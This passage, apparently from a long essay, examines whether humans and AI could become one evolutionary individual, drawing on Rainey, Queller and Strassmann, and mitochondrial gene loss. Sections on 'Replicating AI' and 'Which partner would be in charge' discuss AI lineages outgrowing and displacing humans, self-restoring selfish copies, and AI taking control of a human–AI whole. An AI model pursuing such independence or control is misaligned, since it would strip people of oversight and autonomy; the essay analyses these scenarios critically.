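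Their article, which Rainey co-wrote, also explains why experiments had seemed to show otherwise. Researchers had propagated groups of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* for many generations and found that the evolved groups persisted better than their ancestors, while the cells in them did worse. But they had measured the groups over a full life cycle and the cells over only part of one. A cell lineage that grows slowly in the short term can still leave more descendants over the long term if its group survives.

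This seems right to me as arithmetic, and it

 matters for claims about people. Falling birth rates in societies that use a lot of AI would not show that fitness was passing from people to a larger whole. Someone would have to identify the wholes, and count them and the people over the same period.

Bourrat and colleagues suggest looking at trade-offs instead. A lone cell that divides quickly may be worse at helping a group last, so lineages do well at one or the other. The researchers treat the appearance of a lineage that escapes this trade-off and does well at both as a marker of a transition.

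Michod and Deborah Shelton proposed another measure, counterfactual fitness, which is the fitness a part would have if it left the group. It falls towards zero as a transition proceeds, even while the part does well inside the group. This captures dependence well, but Bourrat and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to measure it. When the partners are of different kinds, it would also count some things as parts that are not, such as a tapeworm, which cannot survive and reproduce without a host.

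Godfrey-Smith uses the term de-Darwinization for what happens to the parts, which lose some of the features that let them evolve on their own. Human cells still vary, divide and resemble their parent cells. But they vary little because they all come from one fertilised egg, and an advantage one cell gains over another has little long-term effect unless that cell is in the germ line. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes and keep only remnants of independent reproduction.

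A de-Darwinized part can still be essential, as liver cells are to a body. People who lost skills or freedom to machines would not be de-Darwinized as long as they kept having children whose traits and numbers did not depend on the success of some larger unit.

### Cooperation and conflict

Queller and Strassmann (2016), in *Problems of multi-species organisms*, focus on what selection produces rather than on Lewontin's conditions for it to work. They define an organism as a unit whose parts, whatever they are, cooperate a great deal and conflict very little. Interaction alone does not make two things one organism. The malaria parasite and its host affect each other's bodies in many ways, but they don't meet the definition because each has evolved to thwart the other.

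Queller and Strassmann's test case is a crustacean, *Cymothoa exigua*, that settles in a fish's mouth, destroys most of the tongue and sits in its place. Some biologists had suggested that it then works as a replacement tongue. Queller and Strassmann classify it as a parasite because related infections stunt the fish's growth and damage its gills. The fish and the crustacean also breed separately, so each can gain by reproducing more than is good for the other.

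Few partnerships between species pass this test. The complex cell with its mitochondria does, and so do aphids with *Buchnera*, bacteria that supply them with essential amino acids and travel in their eggs. Queller and Strassmann reject acacia trees and the ants that guard them, legumes and their nitrogen-fixing bacteria, and animals and most of their gut microbes. They also reject the captive workers that some ants keep, which gather food and defend the nest but sometimes rebel. So subordination and useful work are not enough to make something part of a larger individual.

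Two conditions favour a union of unlike partners but do not guarantee it. The partners pass to the next generation together, so that each gains from the other's reproduction, and something limits conflict between them, such as the inheritance of mitochondria from only one parent. Queller and Strassmann's table lists a wasp called the beewolf and its fungicide-producing bacteria as meeting both conditions, but still places them among the pairs that are not organisms.

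According to the abstract of *Beyond society* (2009), an earlier survey by the same two biologists, the parts of an organism need not touch, belong to one species or even pass on their genes together. By this measure, a person and a program in a distant data centre could in principle form an organism, but only if they had almost no conflicting interests. An AI service that its owner runs for profit, or designs to hold the user's attention, is not an obvious candidate.

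*Contextual organismality* objects to placing a group at one point on a graph of cooperation and conflict, because a change in conditions can strengthen or dissolve the group. This objection applies to AI, because a software update can change the terms of the partnership. Okasha adds that a high level of cooperation need not be a step towards a transition, because partners can stay at an intermediate level indefinitely.

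### Selection without reproduction

All these criteria except the last assume that something reproduces. An AI system might instead persist for a long time, or continue through new versions, without copying itself. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, simulated selection among things that never reproduce.

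In the simulation, places produce two types of unit, A and B, at random. Each A changes its surroundings in a way that makes the place more likely to produce A's later, and the change outlasts the unit. At regular intervals the program destroys all the units, or nearly all of them in some runs. No unit is the parent of another, and earlier units affect later ones mainly through the surroundings they changed.

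In one run, B's started with twice the production rate of A's, but only A's altered their surroundings. With unlimited resources, A's made up 83% of the population after two extinctions. In another run, only one place in a grid of 100 produced A's at first, and B's lasted twice as long. At each extinction, a unit had a 1% chance of drifting to a neighbouring place instead of disappearing. A's dominated the grid after 20 extinctions and had almost completely taken over after 35. But when B's lasted twice as long and A's were only twice as good at altering their surroundings, the two types ended up about equally common.

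Papale and colleagues therefore replace heredity with what they call memory, meaning anything that keeps the mix of types in a population fairly stable over time. Memory can come from reproduction, but also from a lasting change to the surroundings.

A brand of AI model could spread in this way. Companies might build their software and train their staff around one brand, and so choose it again when the old version shuts down. The brand would become more common even though no model had copied itself. To that extent, the simulations loosen the criteria, which makes it easier for AI to count as something that evolves.

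They give much less support to the case for an AI that merely keeps running. Papale and colleagues say that a population must still regenerate if selection is to explain new traits, and their model has no mutations, so nothing new appears in it. Godfrey-Smith similarly argues that where nothing multiplies, differences in fitness can exist only if the population keeps shrinking. A single worldwide network of people and machines would not belong to a population, so selection could not favor it over anything else.

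The simulations also do not change the position of humans. Papale and colleagues suggest that corporations and other institutions may form populations that evolve without reproducing. If so, a company full of people and AI might be a unit of selection even if it never produced another company. Its employees would still have their children outside it, and selection among companies would not by itself make them parts of a larger individual.

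### A checklist for human–AI wholes

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, uses a looser set of criteria: the size of a society, how far its members specialise, and whether they can survive apart from it. A society could meet all three without ever leaving an offspring society. The stricter theories suggest these questions instead:

1. Are there many human–AI wholes that differ from one another, or only one network?
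2. Do they give rise to new wholes, or does something else reliably regenerate them, rather than their simply growing or lasting?
3. Do the new wholes resemble particular earlier ones?
4. Do some wholes leave more successors because of how their people and machines work together, and not just because they started with better members?
5. Does selection among the wholes outweigh competition inside them?
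6. Do the people and the AI pass to the next generation together, or can either leave and reproduce elsewhere? *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* uses the ability to withdraw to separate a common interest that is necessary from one that depends on circumstances.

Individuality can be a matter of degree. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* treats it that way, but places the main threshold at the point where some members commit irreversibly to helping others reproduce. That threshold comes from transitions in which relatives form a group. For people and AI, the closest equivalent would be the point where neither could reproduce except as part of the whole.

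## Theory: proposed routes from humans and AI to one individual

Rainey argues that outside conditions could tie human reproduction to the copying of AI before either partner needed the other.

### Reeds in a pond

Rainey explains scaffolding with an imaginary pond that holds many types of single-celled microbes that can swim and need oxygen. The microbes use up most of the oxygen in the water, so they grow well only at the surface, and to stay there they need something to hold on to. The pond happens to have reeds. One cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat around the stem. The mat gets heavier until it collapses and dies. Cells from another reed's mat can then start a new mat on the empty reed.

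The cells are the same as before, but the mats now meet Lewontin's conditions. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, so they can differ. When a mat dies, it makes room for another mat's offspring. Each mat grows from a single cell, so it resembles the mat that cell came from. The reeds and the gaps between them are the scaffold.

Selection among mats can now favour cells that use resources to make glue and so divide slowly, if the glue makes their mat last long enough to found more new mats. The cells gradually get better at being parts of a mat, although they started with no ability to live as parts of one.

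In the last step, which Rainey calls endogenization, the mats evolve to do for themselves what the pond did for them. They might evolve a life cycle in which some cells build the mat and others leave to start new ones, as laboratory bacteria have done. Later they might also evolve a boundary and a way to tell their own cells from others, and would then no longer need the reeds.

Laws and customs could play the part of the reeds for people. Rainey first considers a scaffold for whole groups of people and finds it nearly hopeless. A government would have to assign everyone to a group, forbid people to migrate or have children outside it, split every group that met some target, and let the new groups replace the ones that had failed. Each group would still be a genetic mixture, so new groups might not resemble old ones. People would also gain by breaking costly rules, so the government would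 always have to enforce them.

### Devices that children inherit

Rainey thinks it would be much easier to scaffold pairs of one person and one AI device. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. The algorithms on their devices also vary because they adapt to their users. These algorithms influence health, travel and the choice of a partner, all of which can affect how many children someone has. But the devices do not reproduce.

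Rainey's solution is a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and requires parents to copy what their own devices have learned onto a new device for each child. Children then inherit both genes and trained algorithms from their parents, so the pairs of human and AI vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Nothing has to be added to an egg or a sperm cell. In an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) adds that the hardware and the operating system can change completely, as long as the learned state of the algorithms reaches the child. Parents already do a little of this when they hand down an old phone with its apps or add a child to the family's subscriptions.

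At first only the device would depend on its partner, since a person could throw it away. Rainey expects selection to change this. If some people work especially well with their devices and have more children as a result, and those children's devices work the same way, later generations would contain more people suited to life with such a device. Eventually people might do badly without one, and the law would no longer be necessary. As support, Rainey cites an experiment in which researchers maintained both red and green bacteria in mixed communities by selecting the communities by colour.

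The proposed mechanism is very simple, but a law about copying would not be enough to make it work. Differences between the devices would also have to cause differences in how many children their users have, fairly consistently over many generations. An assistant that makes its user richer or calmer would affect selection only if it also changed that number. Selection would also be slow. If a human generation lasts 27 years, ten rounds would take 270 years, whereas the bacterial communities went through 35 rounds in about ten weeks.

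Rainey also worries that a state, a political party or a religious group could use the copying rule to spread algorithms that serve its own goals. This would also weaken the evolutionary case. If one authority put the same algorithms on every device, the devices would no longer differ between families, and selection among human-device pairs could act only on differences between the humans.

### The hammer objection

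Rainey raises the objection that a hammer seems to qualify too. Hammers can affect how well people survive. Their design changes as makers respond to users, and people pass the designs on. A law could require parents to give each child a copy of the family hammer, and families with better hammers might have more children. Rainey accepts that the two cases are strikingly similar, but replies that AI can learn from its user and respond immediately, largely by itself. A person and an AI device can therefore adapt to each other much faster than a carpenter and a hammer can.

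This is a good reason to think that AI would be a more important partner than a hammer, but a weaker reason to think that AI, unlike a hammer, could become part of an individual, because Lewontin's conditions don't mention learning. Learning even makes one of those conditions, heredity, harder to meet. An inherited hammer stays the same, but an assistant that learns quickly from a daughter soon stops resembling her mother's.

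Rainey gave another answer in an October 2025 draft of *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, arguing that tools and their owners do not form lineages together because people have to make tools afresh in each generation, as beavers have to rebuild dams. Language comes closer, because every child acquires it, but it has no interests apart from those of its speakers. In the published version, Rainey instead accepts that dams and tools can outlast their makers, but says that they typically remain part of the environment rather than part of how the next generation develops.

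A family farm is an awkward case for this distinction. Parents shape it over decades, children grow up on it and learn from it, and it can affect how many children they later have. Many societies have laws about who inherits it. If a farm and a farming family aren't one evolutionary individual, an inherited AI assistant would need more than inheritance to become part of one. The most plausible extra requirement, taken from symbiosis, is that neither partner can reproduce without the other.

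### How much of a family's assistant would survive

A made-up example shows how hard the heredity condition is to meet. Suppose a human generation lasts 27 years and a company updates its assistants twice a year, so a family's assistant goes through 54 updates in a generation. Suppose also that this assistant differs from the average one in some way that matters, such as being unusually cautious about money, and that each update preserves a fixed share *r* of the difference. The share left after one generation is *r*<sup>54</sup>.

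| Share of the difference kept at each update | Left after one generation | Left after two generations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| 95% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 58% | 34% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% |

If each update to a family's assistant keeps 90% of what distinguishes it from other families' assistants, almost none of that difference is left by the time the children have children. To keep even half of it for one generation, each update would have to preserve about 98.7%.

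Copying from both parents makes the loss worse. If the child's assistant starts as an average of the two parents' assistants, and the second parent's is typical, the first parent's difference is immediately halved, so the 58% in the table becomes 29%. Rainey prefers copying from one parent for a different reason: it limits conflict, as it does for mitochondria.

An update that changes every assistant in the same way preserves the differences between families. Those differences are lost when an update overwrites what is particular to one family. A company could avoid much of this loss by storing the learned state separately, perhaps as notes on the user's preferences and past conversations, and carrying the notes unchanged from one model to the next. This is close to what Rainey calls for in the essay. But a new model may use the same notes differently, which matters because the assistant's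 behaviour, rather than the notes themselves, could affect how many children someone has.

So assistants that a company updates centrally could differ heritably between families only in this personal layer and in the choice of company, which parents might pass on as they pass on a bank or a newspaper. With only a handful of companies, there would be few types to inherit, so this would be limited heredity in Szathmáry's sense. Everything else is the same for all of a company's customers. A mother and daughter with the same provider would have similar assistants mainly because both run the current version, as would two strangers with that provider.

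Even a lasting resemblance between a family's assistants might come from the people rather than from copying the assistant. A cautious daughter of cautious parents would probably train any new assistant to be cautious. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing people who received a copy of their parents' assistant with people who started with a new one, and checking whether the copy still made a difference decades later.

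*Cognition spaces* (2026) suggests that human–AI pairs could also become a unit of selection through ideas that move easily between human minds and machines. Machines copy ideas quickly and with little effort, and the ideas that spread this way need not serve human interests. This could change how people think, but ideas that pass between strangers as easily as between parents and children would give the pairs very little heredity of their own.

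### AI as the coordinating centre

Rainey and Hochberg's 2025 opinion piece in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* starts from one large system instead of many personal devices. The opening paragraphs, which Bownds (2025) reproduces in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, describe a hypothetical AI embedded across the whole world. It has no single location and does not replicate, but it works as a unit. Economic and other competition, as well as design, might produce it. It would advise people, mediate between them and probably modify its own code in response to feedback.

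In the most extreme case, this AI would be the informational centre of a new individual. It would coordinate people's behaviour, memory and decisions, while people would provide energy, bodies and the means of reproduction. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes the people in this scenario as "subcomponents of an AI-coordinated entity".

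Rainey and Hochberg point to early mechanisms that are already visible, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology. AI influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they have access to. People train AI, which then shapes what they do. As people rely on AI to remember and decide things, they may find it harder to manage without it.

These are signs of influence and dependence, which can grow without a new individual forming. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a reply to the piece, Shi (2026) makes a similar point and distinguishes five levels of integration between people and AI, from ordinary tool use to a shared memory of events that both partners maintain and revise. AI that organises information for people is already common, but nobody has established the highest level. On Shi's account, even an indispensable navigation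 system can remain an external aid. People and AI could also come to think together much more closely without becoming a unit of selection, a status that many biological collectives have without thinking as one.

Rainey and Hochberg concede that their main analogy is imperfect. The complex cell arose from two lineages that were already replicating independently, whereas people built AI. In this respect, they write, AI is more like agriculture or language. Both changed human evolution enormously, and people now depend on them. But the concession is significant because Rainey's own later article lists language among the innovations that did not produce a new evolutionary individual, the kind of transition he and Hochberg have in mind for AI.

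Their scenario also needs more than one whole for selection to act on. Bownds reads the piece as suggesting that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of culture and AI, which would provide several wholes. But Rainey argued in 2023 that societies do not produce offspring societies the way beehives produce offspring colonies. When one society expands and replaces another, it is more like grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in Britain. Giving each society its own AI would not be enough to make societies reproduce.

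### Three routes

In 2026 Rainey returned to the problem that AI comes from within the human lineage. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* examines biological cases in which a lineage produced something new and then had to coexist with it. A duplicated gene usually stays an ordinary part of the organism. At the opposite extreme are the transmissible cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, in which tumour cells escaped their original bodies and became lineages that spread between animals and evolve independently. Rainey is interested in a third possibility, in which the new component becomes an inherited part of a larger individual. Experiments with microbes come fairly close, since mutant cells that exploit a simple group can go on to found new groups, but the partners in those experiments are relatives.

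Rainey describes three routes by which humans and AI might become one individual, depending on whether the AI persists, replicates or passes from parents to children.

**Persistent AI.** Here AI systems coordinate human affairs but do not reproduce. Companies retrain them and keep the changes that work, so they improve without having offspring. Rainey says today's large language models broadly fit this description. Only the people reproduce, and the AI alters the conditions under which they do so, as the reeds did for the cells. In a borderline case, institutions might allow people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Rainey thinks even this would remain largely outside full individuality, because the human–AI whole would not reproduce. According to the 2025 draft, persistence can scaffold a transition in individuality, but reproduction completes it.

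The worldwide AI in the 2025 piece would be a scaffold, so by Rainey's later standard it might prepare a transition but would not complete one. It would also be an odd scaffold, because the reeds worked by having gaps between them that kept the mats apart, and a single system that connects everyone would tend to bring groups together.

**Replicating AI.** In this route, AI systems reproduce, vary and evolve as their own lineages, then form partnerships with people. It looks most like the origin of the complex cell. Rainey expects the partners' interests to diverge at times, so they would need policing, sanctions or partner choice to stay together.

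*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how selection would act in such a partnership. In the model, each copy of an AI system either uses some of its resources to help people or uses them all to replicate. Selection works against helping if every AI lineage shares the benefits, because the lineages that contribute nothing replicate faster. But the copies in one lineage share the same trained model and often the same computers, so one failure can affect all of them. If people prefer to restore the systems that have helped them, helping makes a lineage more likely to recover from such a failure.

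Some invented numbers show how the insurance works. Suppose a selfish copy leaves three copies in a normal period and none after a failure. A helpful copy leaves two in a normal period and one after a failure, because people restore it. Over ten periods with two failures, a lineage of helpful copies grows 256-fold, while a lineage of selfish copies dies out at the first failure. A lineage in which 60% of the copies are helpful grows the most, about 396-fold. Now suppose selfish copies learn to restore themselves and leave an average of half a copy each after a failure. An entirely selfish lineage then grows 1,640-fold, and adding any helpful copies slows its growth.

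Lo and Zhao find other ways the arrangement can fail. A growing AI population can spread human help too thinly. Working out which systems deserve help takes effort, and since everyone benefits from the result, people may leave the work to others. Even when some helpfulness persists, it may be too little for humans to survive. But if AI depends on humans to restore it, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI, which under the model's assumptions stops it from driving humans to extinction.

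In the model, the two populations never merge, whereas in Rainey's account selection makes the partners increasingly dependent on each other. The disagreement probably arises from how the partners reproduce. If a person and an AI system always pass to the next generation together, each gains from the other's success, and deeper dependence does little harm to either. But if AI lineages can replicate separately, a lineage that needs people less can outgrow the others. The route that most resembles the origin of the complex cell is therefore also one in which AI could gain a lot by becoming independent of people, and it could easily end with AI displacing them.

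**Inherited AI.** The last route is a more general version of the 2023 proposal. It requires a stable rule by which children receive an AI system derived from their parents'. The device in that proposal is one example, and the 2025 draft also mentions AI embedded in the nervous system and AI locked to a person's identity. Rainey calls this route the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, and it has the advantage that the pairs would reproduce. It also faces all the difficulties of keeping one family's AI different from another's for decades. Rainey adds that it could produce the same result as the replicating route, though one partnership would form from the outside in and the other from the inside out.

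The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) makes clear that the paper does not predict that any of this will happen. The institute planned a workshop on the subject in Plön, Germany, for November 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December. A gathering of AI researchers and evolutionary scientists, planned for October at Harvard, had a similar question on its agenda. Its announcement, ProSocial World's *Evolving AI*, starts from the premise that AI can be seen as a major transition and lists as a topic what evidence would show that a new system of inheritance or individuality is emerging.

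### Firms copied through their AI

Companies may be a more promising place to look for reproduction than families. They vary and compete, but seldom produce new companies that closely resemble the originals, because training people and transferring an organisation's structure is expensive. Rainey suggests that AI could change this, and credits Thore Schönfeldt, of the University of Vienna, with ideas on the subject. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* describes firms in which people and AI agents work together like colleagues.

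The agents learn how the firm operates by working with its staff. The owners then copy the agents to a new site, which also transfers the firm's routines, accumulated knowledge and training methods. The new firm hires people where it needs them and trains them to fit. If it earns enough, it can produce further firms in the same way, and firms that cannot get the resources leave no descendants. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people by how well they comply with the AI's routines.

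This works much better than the inherited assistant in some respects. Owners can copy software almost perfectly without waiting 27 years. The firms would have identifiable parents, and the market would determine which left more offspring. Schönfeldt calls the results preliminary, and the analysis is theoretical, but this kind of reproduction seems quite feasible.

It is much less clear that the people would be part of what reproduces. The new firm inherits its AI and routines but recruits its staff from outside, as a young bean plant picks up nitrogen-fixing bacteria from the soil. Queller and Strassmann do not count the plant and its bacteria as one organism. Employees can also resign, and they have their children outside the firm. Schönfeldt argues that belonging to such a firm would give people fitness advantages they could not get elsewhere, but a good salary raises evolutionary fitness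 only if it leads to more children.

Copied firms could therefore become evolutionary individuals made of software and routines, and people would be a resource that each new firm has to find. That might be a transition, and it could greatly affect working life, but humans would be outside the new individual. They would be closer to being part of it if each firm drew its staff mainly from the children of its parent firm's staff, and if people could hardly raise children without belonging to a firm.

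### Which partner would be in charge

Rainey argues that having created AI would not guarantee humans control of a partnership with it. If selection acted on the human–AI whole, it would favour whatever arrangement made the whole more successful, whichever partner came first. Control would tend to go to the component best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information, which might be the AI. Rainey cites the complex cell as a precedent, in which one microbe gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion.

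The argument removes a false reassurance, but it does not show that AI would end up in charge. The cell's history can even support the guess that people would. On the common account, one microbe took in another, and the genes of the host's descendants ended up in the nucleus. In the inherited-device proposal, people are more like that host, since they carry the AI and it is copied only when they have a child. In the 2025 scenario, the AI coordinates and people reproduce, so the two jobs that Rainey associates with control are split between them.

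Companies and governments are a third party that the cell did not have. They decide what an AI system does, so they could use it to control the people who depend on it, even if the AI itself controlled no one.

In a 2023 essay, Rainey grants that the matter depends on perspective. Both partners would probably have lost the ability to reproduce on their own, and both would serve the whole, but Rainey fears that humans would be the subordinate partner. Hochberg argues that such a change need not be threatening, since many earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy and led to more stable forms of organisation. Neither expects humans to become vestigial. Even Rainey gives people an "essential but subordinate role", because the new individual could not reproduce without them.

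## The biological record: what became of the parts

The forecast that people would be subordinate but essential relies heavily on biology. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* states that in every known transition of this kind the parts gradually lost autonomy. That generalisation holds up well, but only some of those parts stayed indispensable, while others later lost their function too.

### From bacterium to mitochondrion

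Mitochondria descend from a free-living bacterium, probably a member or close relative of the alphaproteobacteria. Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues (2024), in *Mitochondrial genomes revisited*, think this ancestor had thousands of protein-coding genes. *Pelagibacter ubique*, a modern alphaproteobacterium of the open ocean, has about 1,350, and its genome is among the smallest of any free-living cell.

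The bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, and its descendants became an organelle, a working body within the cell, called the mitochondrion. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) reports that 1,000 to 3,000 of the bacterium's genes disappeared or moved into the host's DNA along the way. Most of them left the organelle's DNA early. Butenko and colleagues infer that mitochondrial DNA coded for at least 69 proteins in the last common ancestor of all living complex cells, about 1.8 billion years ago. *MitoCOGs*, a comparison of thousands of mitochondrial genomes, also found that this ancestor's mitochondria had far fewer genes than even the simplest known alphaproteobacteria.

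Lineages have since lost different numbers of these genes. One jakobid, a free-living single-celled organism, keeps 67, while some relatives of the malaria parasite keep only one or two. Human mitochondrial DNA has 37 genes, as *Mitochondrial tRNA-Derived Diseases* reports. Thirteen code for proteins, and the other 24 code for RNA molecules that help build them. *Mitochondrial Proteomes in Neural Cells* describes an inventory of 1,136 proteins in human mitochondria, so about 99% of the kinds of protein there come from genes in the nucleus.

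A gene moves to the nucleus in several steps:

1. A mitochondrion breaks open, for example, and a piece of its DNA ends up in one of the cell's chromosomes.
2. The copy acquires a control sequence that switches it on there, and usually a tag that marks its protein for delivery to mitochondria.
3. The cell makes the protein outside the mitochondrion and passes it in through channels in the mitochondrion's membranes.
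4. The mitochondrion's own copy is now redundant, and later mutations can remove it.

Working genes almost never move the other way, so a gene's move is nearly always permanent. Genes that have stayed may still move later.

The nucleus controls the mitochondrion, which can't grow or copy its DNA without proteins encoded in the nucleus. In nearly all complex cells, even the enzyme that copies the mitochondrion's genes into RNA is encoded there. This enzyme resembles a viral one and replaced the version used by the mitochondrion's bacterial ancestor, which only jakobids seem to have kept.

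Replacement of this kind was common. *Keeping mtDNA in Shape between Generations* points out that "transfer to the nucleus" literally describes only a minority of cases. In yeast, about 10% of the nuclear genes for mitochondrial proteins clearly descend from the bacterium. In mice and humans, about 35% of the proteins that the cell sends to its mitochondria closely match those of *Rickettsia*, a living alphaproteobacterium. Some of the rest may have changed too much to recognise, but most come from genes of other origins, which took over or supplemented the work of the bacterium's genes.

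### Why parts lose genes

The simplest reason is redundancy. A bacterium inside a cell doesn't need genes for finding food in open water, so a mutation that destroys one of them does no harm.

Keeping a gene in the nucleus also takes less energy, because a human cell holds hundreds to thousands of copies of the mitochondrial genome but usually only one nucleus. Butenko and colleagues cite a comparison that fits this explanation. The genes that complex cells lost altogether tend to have low activity in a present-day alphaproteobacterium, the genes that moved to the nucleus have medium activity, and the genes that stayed in the mitochondrion have the highest.

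Despite these two reasons for moving genes to the nucleus, Butenko and colleagues doubt that most transfers helped at first. When researchers moved mitochondrial genes to the nucleus in yeast, even the successful transfers left the cells with some defects. The team therefore proposes that many natural transfers happened by accident, in small populations whose mitochondria mutated quickly. If the nuclear copy of a gene works slightly worse than the original, selection preserves the original in a large population. In a small one, chance can outweigh selection, and mutations may destroy the original throughout the population before selection removes the inferior copy. The cells then depend on the nuclear copy, which later mutations improve.

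Population size strongly affects whether a slightly harmful variant takes over. By a standard formula in population genetics, a new variant that lowers reproduction by 0.1% is about 80% as likely as a neutral one to take over a population of 100. In a population of a million, it has practically no chance.

This proposal would explain why mitochondrial genomes in most lineages have barely changed for a billion years, while those in a few have shrunk in sudden bursts. It is still a reconstruction, and nobody has observed such a burst. If it is right, a part can become more dependent on the whole without benefiting it, at least at first. People's growing dependence on AI would then be poor evidence that selection was improving some human–AI combination.

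Gene loss also has limits. The gene *atp1*, which codes for part of the machinery that produces the cell's fuel, has moved to the nucleus at least 16 times in separate lineages, but other genes have hardly ever moved. Many of the remaining genes code for water-repelling proteins, and they may have stayed because a cell tends to send such proteins to the wrong place when it makes them outside the mitochondrion. Another hypothesis is that mitochondria need some genes inside them to respond quickly to chemical changes. Neither explanation covers every gene. Biologists know of no oxygen-breathing complex cell whose mitochondria have lost all their DNA, even after nearly two billion years of gene loss.

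Genomes have shrunk similarly in the bacteria that live inside insects, though these partnerships are much younger. *Buchnera*, the aphids' partner, has about 600 genes for proteins, while its free-living relative *E. coli* has over 4,000. An aphid passes only a small number of *Buchnera* to each offspring, and those bacteria rarely exchange genes with outsiders, so harmful mutations build up by chance. *Buchnera* has nevertheless kept most of its genes for making essential amino acids, because aphids can't get enough of them from plant sap. Making these has kept *Buchnera* in most aphids, though a few species have none and rely on a yeast-like fungus instead.

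### Simpler cells and simpler insects

The members of bodies and colonies also seem to have become simpler. McShea (2002), in *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity*, proposed that as a larger whole takes over feeding, defence and reproduction, its members lose internal parts they no longer need. McShea tested this by comparing free-living single cells with the cells of animals and land plants.

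The counts came from published electron-microscope pictures and descriptions. Because descriptions often leave out common parts such as mitochondria, McShea assumed that every cell had a standard set of these unless the source reported one missing, and counted the types of part beyond that set. McShea (2015), in *Three Trends in the History of Life*, gives these averages:

| | Sample size | Free-floating parts only | All parts, including doubtful ones |
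|---|---|---|---|
| Free-living single cells | 26 | 1.69 | 5.54 |
| Animal cells | 30 | 0.36 | 2.77 |
| Land plant cells | 18 | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| Choanoflagellates, close relatives of animals | 5 | 0 | 4.60 |
| Green algae, close relatives of land plants | 10 | 1.40 | 3.90 |

Animal cells have half as many types of part as free-living cells on the widest count, and plant cells have fewer than half. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Comparing the cells with close relatives is fairer because it involves less unrelated evolution, and it mostly gives the same result with a smaller gap. On the narrowest count, however, choanoflagellates have fewer types of part than animal cells, though the sample included only five choanoflagellates.

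The drop by "half" is less dramatic than it looks because it leaves out the standard set. If that set had ten members, the real drop would be from about 15.5 types to 12.8, or 18%. The method could also exaggerate the gap, since a biologist may well list more parts when describing an unfamiliar single-celled species than when describing a familiar liver cell. McShea finds selection for economy a plausible cause but concedes that there is no positive evidence for it.

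A cell with a low count can still be essential. Human red blood cells have lost their nucleus and mitochondria and can't divide. They are about as simple as a cell can get, but a person without them would die. The body needs them as a type, but this doesn't protect any individual cell, which is replaceable and is discarded after about four months.

The evidence for insect societies is more anecdotal. According to McShea, species with larger colonies and more castes tend to have smaller individuals, and members of each caste typically have fewer kinds of behaviour. In some species the workers have no ovaries. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues add that some castes have smaller brains (*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, 2024). They suggest that smaller brains not only save resources but also make members easier to control, although a clever member may be more useful to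 the group.

Honeybee workers still have ovaries, but these are much smaller than the queen's, and the workers usually lay no eggs. One could reasonably call the ovaries vestigial, but not the workers. People could likewise lose particular abilities without becoming useless to a machine culture they were part of.

### Essential, reduced or lost

Mitochondria themselves have met three different fates.

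In animals and other organisms that live on oxygen, mitochondria are specialised and essential. They rely on the cell for almost everything, and it relies on them just as much. Cyanide kills quickly because it blocks a protein complex in mitochondria, and the mitochondrion's own genes still encode three components of that complex.

Where there is little oxygen, that job largely disappears, and many microbes have only remnants of mitochondria. Some of these remnants, called hydrogenosomes, release hydrogen and still produce some fuel by another method, while others, called mitosomes, produce none. Both have lost their DNA. The mitosome of *Giardia*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, still assembles clusters of iron and sulphur atoms that many of the cell's enzymes need. The mitosome of *Entamoeba histolytica*, which causes dysentery, doesn't seem to do this. Its remaining job is probably to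 make sulphur compounds that the parasite needs to form cysts, the tough stage that spreads to new hosts.

These remnants have lost most of their former functions, so they fit the definition of vestigial. Yet Karnkowska and Hampl argue that each must still provide some benefit, because otherwise the cell would not maintain it. A part can therefore be vestigial compared with its ancestor and still be essential to the whole. Reduction can also be reversed. *Evidence for an Independent Hydrogenosome-to-Mitosome Transition in the CL3 Lineage of Fornicates* describes a fish parasite, *Spironucleus salmonicida*, whose ancestors' organelles probably stopped producing fuel, then started again after the lineage acquired genes from another organism.

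The last fate is complete loss. In 2016 Karnkowska, Hampl and their colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has no mitochondria. Biologists had reason to be sceptical, since they had once believed the same of *Giardia* and *Entamoeba* and later found mitochondrial remnants in both. The team sequenced the organism's genome and found no genes for known mitochondrial proteins or the machinery that imports them, and none of the tags that mark those proteins for delivery. Similar searches readily found the genes for other standard structures of complex cells, so the method was not simply failing to detect genes that were there.

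Most complex cells need mitochondria or their remnants to assemble iron–sulphur clusters. *Monocercomonoides* assembles them in the main body of the cell, with a different system whose genes its ancestors acquired from bacteria. The natural conclusion in 2016 was that this system had made the mitochondrion redundant.

Later work complicated this. Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023), in *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, found no trace of mitochondria in two more species of the same group, the oxymonads, and dated the loss to about 100 million years ago. They also studied free-living relatives of the oxymonads, which have kept a remnant of the mitochondrion even though they too have the replacement system and it works outside the organelle. The remnant's only essential role appears to be supplying small chemical groups for a cycle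 that regenerates the amino acid methionine.

Oxymonads lack that cycle. Novák and colleagues suggest that their ancestors may have lost it when they moved into animal guts, which left the organelle with no essential function. On this account, the cell could do without its mitochondria only after another system had taken over one of their jobs and the move into guts had removed the need for the other.

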